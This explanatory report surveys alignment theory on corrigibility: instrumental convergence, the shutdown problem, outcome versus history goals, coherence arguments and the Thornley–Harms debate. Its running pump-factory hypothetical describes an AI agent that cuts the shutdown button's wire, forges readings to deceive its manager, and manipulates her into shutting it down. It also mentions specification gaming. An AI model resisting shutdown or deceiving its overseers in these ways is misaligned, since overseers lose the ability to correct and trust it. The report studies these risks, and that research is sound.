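# Does general intelligence require consequentialist optimisation, and does corrigibility cost capability?

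## What do consequentialist optimisation, general intelligence and corrigibility mean?

In AI research, *corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to let the people it serves stop, change or correct it, without resisting, deceiving or manipulating them. The term entered the technical literature in 2015, when four researchers asked how to build a highly capable machine with no incentive to resist being switched off, and reported that they did not know. Some alignment theorists (people who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) have since come to think that the difficulty comes from intelligence itself. They hold that a generally intelligent agent must choose its actions by their final outcomes, so an agent built to accept correction will be less capable than it might have been, or will not stay corrigible for long. Others reply that an agent can plan just as well for goals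 about how things happen, and that keeping a certain relationship with its overseers can be such a goal.

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a pump factory. Its only goal is to have as many finished pumps as possible in the warehouse on 31 December. The agent orders steel, plans the shifts and writes the control software for the machines. In June the plant manager finds that it has been running the presses past their safety limits, and she reaches for the agent's shutdown button. She is the *principal*, the person or group whom the agent serves and who may correct it. The goal doesn't mention her or the button, but an agent that plans well enough will notice that pressing the button would stop pump production.

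Saying that such an agent "wants" something does not require any view about its inner life. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that readers who dislike the word can take it to mean that the agent acts as if it wanted that thing.

### Planning across domains

Writers on this subject use "intelligence" in a minimal sense. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) starts from the ability to optimise for a goal in a given environment, and describes artificial general intelligence as the capacity for long-term, strategic planning across a wide range of tasks. *General intelligence*, then, is the ability to reach goals across many domains, including unfamiliar ones.

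*Consequentialist planning* means choosing actions by predicting their results and picking the ones whose results score best. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a chess program as a narrow example. The program searches the tree of moves and replies and plays the move with the best expected result, but it can predict only what happens on the board. People can predict chains of results that cross domains. In Arbital's example, a person plays a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives to the supermarket for milk.

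The factory agent needs chains of this second sort. Calling a supplier leads to steel and then to pumps. A loan, a better maintenance schedule or a long holiday for the plant manager might also lead to pumps. All of these are in the agent's *strategy space*, the set of plans or policies it can choose from, and the same search that finds the supplier can find the holiday. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet.

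A system can also behave much like a planner without looking ahead. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and its main example is natural selection, which has no model of the future but keeps whatever worked in the past. A program that learns the video game Pong by trial and error may likewise only repeat moves that used to win. Such systems differ from planners when the environment changes. For example, natural selection did not respond at once when humans began to use birth control.

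### A word with too many jobs

"Consequentialist" can describe a way of planning, a kind of goal or a moral theory, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the first two.

The easiest sense of consequentialism to set aside is the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best results. An agent that maximises pumps holds no view on right and wrong, and Bostrom separates the question of what a system will do from whether its conduct is rational in some richer sense or morally justifiable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* does use ethical terms, describing safe motivations as "virtuous" or "deontological" (concerned with duties and prohibitions), but it proposes a practical test of whether they result in safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI actually meets.

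As a kind of goal, consequentialism concerns what the agent's score depends on. An *outcome goal* depends only on the final state of the world, such as the number of pumps on 31 December. A *history goal* depends on the whole course of events. A *relational goal* is a history goal about how the agent has dealt with a particular person or group, such as never having put itself beyond the manager's correction during the year. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, illustrates the difference by comparing humans *ultimately* ending up in control with humans *remaining* in control. An agent could achieve the first by disempowering humans now and restoring their control much later, but doing so would rule out the second.

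Agents that plan in the same way can have different kinds of goals. Byrnes sketches an agent that considers many plans, rates each on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", and carries out the plan with the best combined rating. This agent predicts and compares as the chess program does, but only part of what it plans for is an outcome.

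If intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, as Bostrom defines it, then general intelligence involves consequentialist planning more or less by definition. The remaining dispute is about goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which seems to leave room for history goals too. But he offers it as a claim about which agents are logically possible, and says that a given goal may not be easy to install. Theorists who think that intelligence favours outcome goals therefore need some further premise. One candidate is a *coherence argument*: an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function (a numerical score for whatever the agent cares about) will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards.

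### Why an ordinary goal gives a reason to resist

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and an unchanged goal. Bostrom argues that if an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can usually do something to further it later if it survives. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence. He also argues that such an agent has a reason to keep its goal unchanged. For example, an agent that wants to make pumps will make more of them if it keeps that goal than if its designers switch its goal to making valves. Both arguments depend on the agent giving weight to the future, so a *myopic agent*, which gives no weight to effects beyond a short horizon, has little reason to protect itself.

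*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the part about resources into a small mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allots resources to regions and acts in each, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions, so for a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, *U*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₖ) = *U*(*s*ₖ). More resources can only enlarge the set of feasible strategies, so they never hurt. The agent will therefore tend to take them even from a region whose state it does not care about, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. The model assumes that the agent has an outcome goal, as expressed by the equation, and derives what follows from such goals. It does not establish whether intelligent agents must have them.

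Suppose the factory makes 100,000 pumps if it runs all year and 40,000 if the manager presses the stop button in June, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to press it or not. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 70,000 pumps on average. Cutting the button's wire takes effort that reduces output by 5,000 pumps, but it guarantees that the factory runs all year, so the agent can expect 95,000. The agent therefore cuts the wire. It does so without malice or fear of death, and it would do so even if it knew that the manager had meant to give it a different goal, because it ranks its plans by the goal it has.

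Designers can reward the agent for being shut down so that it doesn't resist, but too large a reward gives it a reason to cause the shutdown. Suppose they credit a stopped agent with 130,000 pumps. Leaving the button alone is then worth 115,000, while giving up 5,000 to make sure that the manager presses it is worth 125,000, so the agent has a reason to alarm her. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the term, proves that the agent will give up some of its payoff to prevent the press when the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause the press when the reward is too high. The proof uses a model with three steps: the agent acts, observes whether the programmers pressed the button, and acts again.

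Soares and colleagues, who include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, attribute the incentive to avoid shutdown to "almost any" utility function. In a later page, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI would seek to avoid shutdown whatever its goals. The older wording is safer because Goldstein's proposed AI, whose goal is to be shut down, is an exception. However, Soares and colleagues had already pointed out in 2015 that such a system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button.

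### The shutdown problem

The *shutdown problem* is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem starts with agents that can take the button into account and hardly arises for weaker systems. Thornley's example of a weaker system is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people can turn it off and could not prevent it if it did, so whether it stops depends on people alone.

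Soares and colleagues use shutdown as a miniature of something larger. An agent counts as corrigible, for them, if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
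4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

In the factory, an agent breaks the third condition if it sees the frayed wire behind the button and doesn't tell anyone. It breaks the fourth if it has written machine software that ignores the stop command, even if the agent itself stops when told to.

The same paper also lists five requirements on the utility function in the shutdown model, which later writers have sometimes used in place of the conditions above. Nayebi (2026) presents a paraphrase of the five as a definition of corrigibility. *Simplifying Corrigibility* points out that the 2015 authors did not offer them as a definition, and their wording supports this, since they call the five the minimum that a solution to the shutdown problem must satisfy. Four of the requirements concern the button and the agent's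 successors. The fifth says that the agent should otherwise maximise its normal utility function, which in effect requires that corrigibility not reduce the agent's performance while nobody intervenes.

Patching an agent's incentives achieves little. Designers might add a penalty for deceiving the programmers, but an agent that still gains from their false beliefs has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues think running such a search is a mistake, even if everybody expects it to fail. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal helps. An agent that maximises human satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies people, may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Even "shut down" is hard to define when heavy machinery is moving,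 because cutting the controls at once could hurt someone nearby.

### Broader senses of corrigibility

In a 2017 essay also titled *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix his mistakes, keep him informed, clarify his preferences, leave him in effective control of his resources, and continue to do all this. He prefers an "act-based" agent, which works from its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer normally wants the agent to stop when the button is pressed, so it stops, without any balancing of payoffs. Christiano also expects errors to shrink, because an agent that roughly understands what its overseer wants can tell that the overseer would like that understanding to improve, and so helps improve it. He calls this a broad basin of attraction.

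According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Max Harms, Harms would make corrigibility the agent's only objective. He objects that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on some main goal, such as making the world good, and that the main goal then gives the agent reasons to resist shutdown.

In the factory example, an agent that is corrigible in the narrow sense lets the manager press the button and does nothing to keep her from wanting to. An agent that is corrigible in Christiano's sense would have told her about the presses in May. One that is corrigible in Harms's sense would care about pumps only because she asked for them. There is no reason to expect these different requirements to have the same effect on capability.

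### What a capability cost can be

A *capability cost* is what an agent loses in task performance, or needs in extra training or computation, because it is corrigible. Thornley argues that the size of this cost matters because developers may choose useful agents over shutdownable ones if they can't make agents that are both. The term covers several different losses, and showing that one is zero doesn't show that the others are.

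One kind of capability loss is a lower score when nobody intervenes. In the example, this would mean the factory makes fewer pumps than it would under an agent that ignored the manager, even if she never presses the button. The fifth requirement in the 2015 paper rules out this loss.

A different loss arises when the principal intervenes wrongly. Suppose the manager misreads a gauge and stops a healthy factory. If she does this with probability *q*, and each mistaken stop loses *V* pumps, the expected loss is *qV*. Better agent design cannot remove this loss entirely, because Soares and colleagues define corrigibility as cooperation with what the creators *regard* as a correction. The agent may warn her that the gauge is faulty, but if she insists, it stops. This loss has to be weighed against the losses that her justified stops prevent.

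Corrigibility may also reduce capability by ruling out some strategies. Byrnes concedes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares whether humans remain in control, but he regards this more as a fact about the strategic landscape than as a flaw in the design. *Paying the corrigibility tax*, a 2023 post about a system that searches over possible states of the world, says that corrigibility might be straightforward to add but would leave the system much less capable. How much such a loss matters depends on how capability is measured, because some of the excluded strategies are *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Soares and colleagues cite an evolutionary algorithm whose task was to design an oscillator; one of its solutions used the circuit board as a radio to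 pick up signals from nearby computers. An agent barred from such strategies scores lower on the stated objective but may lose nothing that its principal values.

Corrigibility also takes extra training and computation. Someone has to produce the corrigible disposition, test it and keep it working, and Byrnes expects that making his sketch reliable could require humans in the loop and considerable caution. The agent also has to use its own time and resources, for example to write machine software that obeys the button. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should devote to this, but they note that the answer cannot be "at all costs", because an agent with that instruction might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

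### Two separate questions

This report asks whether a generally intelligent agent must have outcome goals, and how much corrigibility reduces capability in any of the ways above. Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for a powerful mind tends to merge the two questions, since it suggests that the same feature of intelligence produces both the outcome goals and the loss of capability.

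Either question could have a reassuring answer even if the other does not. Suppose intelligence does not require outcome goals, and the factory agent is a brilliant planner whose goal includes never putting itself beyond the manager's correction. If the manager is nervous and stops the line every week over nothing, the factory will make far fewer pumps than it could have. Now suppose intelligence does require outcome goals. An agent that cares only about the December count may still defer to a manager who presses the button only when continuing would wreck the machinery and the rest of the year's output, because stopping is then the best plan for making pumps. This second kind of deference does not reduce output as long as the manager's judgement agrees with the agent's goal. Christiano objects to it because a slight divergence between the agent's values and the overseer's would turn the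 two into adversaries.

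## How do goals about final outcomes differ from goals about histories, and does coherence favour either?

Whether a generally intelligent agent must have outcome goals depends on what may count as an outcome, and decision theory leaves that more open than the word suggests. Take a *history* to be the complete list of states of the world and actions of the agent, in order: *h* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₖ). A designer can score histories in at least three ways:

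- by the last state alone, *U*(*h*) = *u*(*s*ₖ);
- by a sum of rewards, *U*(*h*) = *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + …, where each reward depends only on the state and the action at that step;
- by the whole history, *U*(*h*), with no restriction on how the number depends on the list.

A utility function over the last state is a sum of rewards in which every reward before the end is zero, and a sum of rewards is one way of scoring a whole history. In the pump factory, counting the pumps in the warehouse on 31 December requires only the last state. Penalising the agent for every hour that the presses run past their limits requires a reward at each step. A rule that the agent may raise output only after the manager approves requires the history, unless the current state shows whether she approved.

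Now suppose that in June the manager must decide whether to leave the agent running. In one history, the agent shows her the true pressure readings, and she leaves it on after studying them. In another, it shows her forged readings, she leaves it on because of them, and the agent then puts the genuine file back. By December the two worlds match. The agent is running, the warehouse holds 100,000 pumps, and the manager remembers approving the agent after looking at some numbers. An outcome goal has to score these histories equally, because *u* receives the same input both times, but a history goal can score the second one lower.

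An agent whose goal scores honest and deceptive histories equally when they end in the same outcome may still prefer to lie, because lying can make a better outcome more likely. Suppose the factory ends the year with 100,000 pumps if the agent is left on and 40,000 if it is not. True readings give the agent a 60% chance of being left on, and forged readings make this certain. Honesty is then worth 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 = 76,000 pumps and forgery is worth 100,000, so an agent with the outcome goal forges the readings. If a history goal deducts 30,000 for deceiving the manager, forgery is worth 70,000 and the agent tells the truth, but if it deducts only 20,000, the agent still lies. A history goal can penalise deception, but it prevents the lie here only if whoever sets the goal makes the penalty larger than 24,000 pumps.

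Rewards per step can penalise the forgery when it happens, so they are enough for this example. They are not enough for every task. David Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies or as a ranking of histories. For each of these they found examples that no such reward function captures. ("Markov" means that the reward depends only on the current step.)

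For example, suppose the factory agent inspects one supplier's delivery in the morning and another's in the afternoon, applying a strict or a lenient standard each time, and its task is to use the same standard for both. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the morning and afternoon rewards for each standard. If both fair policies (strict both times or lenient both times) are optimal, then *r*₁(strict) + *r*₂(strict) = *r*₁(lenient) + *r*₂(lenient) = *M*. The two unfair policies earn *r*₁(strict) + *r*₂(lenient) and *r*₁(lenient) + *r*₂(strict). Together, these totals contain the same four rewards as the fair policies' totals, so they add up to 2*M*, and at least one unfair policy earns *M* or more. Therefore, no choice of rewards makes both fair policies optimal and both unfair ones worse.

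### Writing the past into the state

The supplier problem disappears if the afternoon state includes the standard that the agent used in the morning, because the afternoon reward can then depend on whether the morning and afternoon standards match. This technique, called *state augmentation*, also works for deception. The state can include a component *m* that starts at 0, changes to 1 the first time the agent deceives the manager, and stays at 1. The score "pumps minus 30,000 × *m*" is then a utility of the last state. For an arbitrary history goal, *m* can be the whole history so far.

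Every goal about histories is also a goal about outcomes if a state can include a record of the history that led to it. The claim that intelligent agents care only about final states therefore rules nothing out unless its defenders specify what a state leaves out.

Byrnes ran into this problem in 2021 when he contrasted preferences over future states with "preferences over trajectories", meaning histories. One commenter objected that states contain records, so an agent can care about history by caring about what a logbook of every event contains years later. The commenter added that what counts as a state depends on the timescale, since a history lesson is one period of a school day but covers whole ages. Another thought that preferences over trajectories were still consequentialist, since they concern what happens in the physical world. Byrnes changed his wording to "any other kind of preference",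 which avoids suggesting that the alternative to caring about future states has one particular mathematical form.

He gave two limiting cases for the logbook. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will, and it then behaves like any other agent with an outcome goal. If nobody can tamper with the book, the agent in effect cares about history, and the book is a detail of its design. The component *m* is like the tamper-proof book, because it is part of the definition of the score and the agent can affect it only through what it actually does. A file called "deceptions.txt" on the factory server is like the book the agent can tamper with.

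Byrnes also granted that, if the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of every atom at some future moment determines everything that happened before. A preference for telling the truth now would then correspond to some ranking of possible arrangements of atoms in 2050. He regards this as a technicality, because the ranking would be unfathomably complicated and the agent would not behave as if it were trying to bring about a particular future. This seems right. In practice, the two kinds of goal differ in whether the agent can repair its score afterwards. An agent that cares about the December pump count can lie in June and lose nothing by December, whereas an agent whose score includes *m* cannot undo the lie's effect on its score.

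His own distinction depends more on timing than on mathematical form. He counts an agent as having a preference over future states if it compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, preferably long after. Wanting diamonds in one distant era and paperclips in a later one still qualifies, even though more than one date matters.

Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction between theories of justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On an *end-state* principle, whether a distribution of goods is just depends only on who has what. On a *historical* principle, it also depends on how people came to have it. If two towns have identical distributions of wealth, one reached through gifts and trade and the other through theft, the two are equally just on an end-state principle. Nozick saw that looking at a sequence of distributions over time does not solve this problem,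 because a list of who held what on each date can still omit whether the goods changed hands by gift or by theft. Rewards assigned per step have the same limitation when the steps leave out the relevant fact.

The counterpart of state augmentation in ethics is to *consequentialise* a moral theory, which means ranking outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. A ban on lying can be consequentialised if "I lied" may be part of an outcome. The ranking often has to be relative to the person acting. If she may not tell one lie to prevent five by other people, the outcome in which she lies must rank below the one in which they do. James Dreier (1993), in *Structures of Normative Theories*, argued that this method can accommodate nearly any moral theory. Nozick had already dismissed such redescriptions as gimmicky, and Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize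 This*, objected that if every theory counts as consequentialist, the label no longer excludes anything. The same objection applies to calling every agent an outcome maximiser.

### Can an agent with preferences over states be corrigible?

Some impossibility results hold when the state is defined narrowly. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), proves one for a world that lasts ten steps. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave the standard axioms for maximising expected utility.) The agent can move between three places, A, B and C, and is rewarded only for where it ends up. After the first step, humans will replace its policy with one that walks to A, unless its first action is to disable the correction. The agent is *weakly* corrigible if at least one of its best policies lets the correction happen, and *strictly* corrigible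 if all of them do.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place. An agent that disables the correction can still walk to A by itself, so correction never increases the reward it can get. Strict corrigibility would require *R*(A) to exceed the largest of *R*(A), *R*(B) and *R*(C), which is impossible. Weak corrigibility requires only that no place have a higher reward than A. But humans want to be able to send the agent to A, B or C, and weak corrigibility to all three corrections requires *R*(A) = *R*(B) = *R*(C), which leaves the agent with no reason to go anywhere.

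The reward might instead depend on whether the humans corrected the agent. If every corrected ending is worth more than every uncorrected one, the agent never disables the correction. But if the humans leave the agent alone by default and it can manipulate them into correcting it, it will do so, like the factory agent whose designers set too high a reward for being shut down.

A commenter on the post gives a shorter argument. An agent in a hallway should go to the right-hand end when a switch is set to R and to the left-hand end when it is set to L. If someone keeps changing the switch, the agent passes the same spot in both directions. No single ranking of positions can explain this, because an agent that only moves to positions it ranks higher never returns to one it has left. A ranking that covers both the agent's position and the switch setting can explain it, but then an agent at the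 wrong end may find it easier to flip the switch than to walk.

TurnTrout chose a cautious title because the proof covers only this small decision process. Another commenter replied that the proof fails when utility depends on the whole trajectory, and TurnTrout gave an example in which every history containing the disabling action gets zero and every other history gets a positive reward that depends on its last state. An agent with this utility lets the humans send it anywhere. TurnTrout still considers the solution hacky, because it works by picking out the bad action in advance, and because manipulating the humans may score as well as leaving them alone. Picking out the bad action is easy in a ten-step world that has only one, but in the factory someone would have to describe every way of getting round the manager.

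Outcome goals alone also don't explain the difficulties of earlier corrigibility research. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues defines utility over the complete histories of its three-step model, as did an earlier paper on making agents indifferent to correction, and Byrnes agreed. Those researchers still found the incentives hard to balance, even though their utility functions weren't limited to the final state.

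One reason may be that corrigibility concerns things that do not happen in the actual history. Suppose an agent prefers stopping to carrying on if its manager presses the button, but most prefers histories in which she never presses it. A critic of Byrnes pointed out that this agent has a reason to make sure she never does. The agent cares whether it stops when she presses the button, but she wants her decision to determine whether it stops. Her control therefore depends partly on what would have happened if she had decided differently. To score that control, a designer needs a utility function over policies, which specify what the agent would do even in situations that never arise, or a goal that refers directly to causes. Byrnes replied that his concept, "the humans will remain in control", already involves causes and counterfactuals, and that he would not insist on the word "trajectories".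 A relational goal therefore has to include the principal's freedom to decide as well as the record of her dealings with the agent.

How broadly one defines a history also affects instrumental convergence. Participants in the discussion of TurnTrout's post agree that the argument for power-seeking applies to utilities over states and over histories of observations, but not to utilities over histories that also list the agent's actions. For example, suppose a deterministic world has two actions per step, one of the two first actions leads to shutdown, and nine steps remain. After shutdown the agent sees the same blank observation nine times, so there is only one history of observations, compared with as many as 512 if it stays on. Most randomly chosen rankings of those histories put one of the 512 first. If histories also list actions, and an agent that is off still formally "acts" without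 effect, there are 512 histories on each side and survival no longer has an advantage. One participant remarks that this last type of goal is too broad, because it allows an agent to care about differences between actions with identical effects. The result is therefore not reassuring about the goals that developers would actually want.

### Whom does a money pump exploit?

A coherence argument seems to avoid these problems by starting from behaviour. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out the usual version in three steps. The first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is *dominated* if another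 available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The standard illustration is a *money pump*. An agent holding vanilla ice cream will pay a cent to swap it for strawberry, another cent to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. After three trades it has its vanilla back and is three cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. If it cares about flavours and money, it could have done better by refusing to trade, and a capable agent would presumably notice and stop.

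The agent may instead care about sequences of trades. If it likes swapping, it has spent three cents on three swaps and has no reason to stop. Byrnes makes the same point about a restaurant customer who keeps paying to exchange one pizza for another. The customer looks foolish if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Thornley, in an exchange with Harms, argues that nobody can predict whether an advanced agent will give up the cycle of trades without first saying something about which things its preferences compare.

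This problem becomes general when utility is defined over complete histories. Take any deterministic policy π, and define *U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π is certain to score 1, the maximum, so every deterministic policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories. A robot that only wiggles its arm does this, and so does an agent that always obeys the stop button. A money pump does not work on either of them at the level of histories, because it has to return the agent to something it had before, minus a cent, and a history with three trades differs from one with none.

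Rohin Shah made this argument in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. It leaves the theorems about expected utility intact, but shows that they have no consequences for behaviour until someone specifies what the agent's preferences are about. An argument that specifies final states has already assumed outcome goals. Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that real agents will care about fairly simple features of the world and not about arbitrary lists of actions. They may be right, but this is a claim about which goals training or design will produce, and it needs its own evidence. Likewise, we can't predict an agent's behaviour from the fact that it has a history goal unless we know which one.

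A critic of Byrnes suggests that a money pump could operate inside an agent, with the part that pursues outcomes exploiting the part that aims to stay under human control. This could happen if the agent's judgement of whether "the humans remain in control" under a given plan depended on how the plan was described, because its planning for paperclips would then favour the most lenient description. If the agent gives each history a single consistent score for human control, it can add that score to its paperclip score and rank its plans by the total, which leaves no inconsistency to exploit. The danger is real, but it comes from a badly defined goal, and a badly defined outcome goal would have the same weakness.

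### Agents without complete preferences

Thornley's main complaint is that the theorems people cite do not support the first step of the coherence argument, even with the objects of preference fixed. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
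2. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Nothing in this theorem concerns dominated strategies. The others have similar gaps.

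| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can inflict a sure loss on agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
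| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | An argument for Completeness and Transitivity, which the theorem takes for granted |

A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the underlying claim more precise and offers a proof that it is false in general.

That leaves money pumps, which philosophers use to argue for the axioms one at a time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) presents pumps he considers compelling for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. He aims to show what rationality requires, not what advanced AI systems will do. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, his arguments for the other three axioms presuppose Completeness, so they hold only if Completeness does.

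An agent that must choose between two options can still lack a preference between them, in one of two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. But it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of case a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent can violate it even if it always chooses something.

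The money-pump argument for Completeness starts with an agent that has an egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and an album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg. It now has the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than what it began with. But its preferences never forced it to make either swap. It can follow the rule "if I previously turned down some option X, I will not choose anything that I like less than X", and keep the album.

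This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the available trades in advance, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the rule now excludes Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. The rule would force the agent to act against its preferences if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so both Y and Z would be worse than what the agent turned down. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

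One commenter on Thornley's post offered to "complete" the agent's preferences for it by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction kept the money pump running, arguing that an agent with no preference would not object. An agent with no memory might well not object, but one that follows Thornley's rule would refuse the second swap. The pump therefore works against agents that have incomplete preferences and also forget what they turned down. It gives them as much reason to remember those options as to complete their preferences.

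### What Harms and Thornley disagree about

Harms thinks this rule is a bait-and-switch. Thornley claims that the agent has no preference and then explains how it chooses, but Harms holds that a pattern of choice just is a set of preferences. He would include in each outcome the alternatives the agent gave up to get it. "The egg, having turned down the egg and a dollar" is then a different and worse outcome than "the egg, having turned down only the album". The agent has complete preferences over these richer outcomes, and Harms concludes that it maximises expected utility over histories after all.

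Thornley accepts that outcomes can always be redescribed so that the axioms hold, but says this is no problem for his proposal. He rejects the idea that choosing one thing over another means preferring it. Suppose an agent has A on Monday and can swap it for the slightly worse A−, which it can then exchange for A+ on Tuesday. An ordinary expected utility maximiser takes A− on Monday to get A+ on Tuesday, although it does not prefer A− to A.

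Harms also finds it strange that the agent's choice depends on what it once turned down. Suppose it must choose between A+ and B, and has no preference between them. If it earlier turned down B+, a better version of B, the rule makes it take A+. If it earlier turned down A++ instead, the rule makes it take B. Thornley grants that this may be a little weird but sees no reason why such an agent should be hard to build.

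Behind this lies a practical disagreement about shutdown. Thornley wants agents that will not pay to change when they are shut down, and he has theorems suggesting that complete preferences make this hard to achieve. Harms answers that a complete ranking is enough if the outcomes include what the agent spends. Consider an agent that can earn one dollar or two or be switched off, and can keep or spend some resources along the way. It should spend resources to earn two dollars instead of one, but not to bring about or prevent being switched off. The following utilities have that effect:

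| | Resources kept | Resources spent |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 1.1 | 1 |
| Two dollars | 2.1 | 2 |
| Switched off | 3 | 0 |

Harms admits that rankings of this kind are fragile. If the agent can earn a thousand dollars, its designers have to raise the value of being switched off for free. A further difficulty is that the agent must prefer being switched off for free to spending resources and earning two dollars, and must prefer spending resources and earning two dollars to earning one dollar for free. By transitivity, it prefers being switched off for free to earning one dollar for free. Harms is right that a utility function exists, but any complete ranking that meets the conditions will have this bias towards being switched off, which an agent with a preferential gap need not have.

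Despite these differences, Harms and Thornley agree that an agent can be coherent without having goals only about future physical facts. Harms stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern's "outcomes" can include whether the agent kept up a certain relationship with its principal, and that such a relational goal satisfies all four axioms. Thornley worries that relational goals may be hard to train reliably, not that they are incoherent.

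### Does the past count?

Decision theorists have long called the assumption that Thornley gives up *separability*. An agent's choices are separable if what it does at any point depends only on the options still ahead, not on how it got there. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Peter Hammond (1988) combined this with the requirement that the acceptable results should depend only on the available results, whatever the order of the choices. He derived complete and transitive preferences that satisfy Independence from these two conditions, applied to every possible decision tree. Adding Continuity gives expected utility.

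The example of the egg and the album shows how the conditions exclude gaps. At the second swap, a separable agent treats the album and the egg alone as equally acceptable, as it would in a fresh choice between them, so it may end up with the egg alone. Offered all three results at once, it would never have taken the egg alone, because it could have had the egg with a dollar. The same three results are available in both cases but the acceptable ones differ, which violates Hammond's other condition. To meet that condition, the agent has to give up either the gap or separability.

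Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989) defended giving up separability. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates Independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good results is no better than either one. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If only the options ahead matter, he is right, and he will be right after every toss he loses. His mother replies that he has had his chance. Machina holds that a risk someone has already borne can still be a reason for acting in a certain way now.

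In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends a related idea he calls *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if starting afresh. Thornley's agent does something similar when it sticks to the album because of what it gave up earlier.

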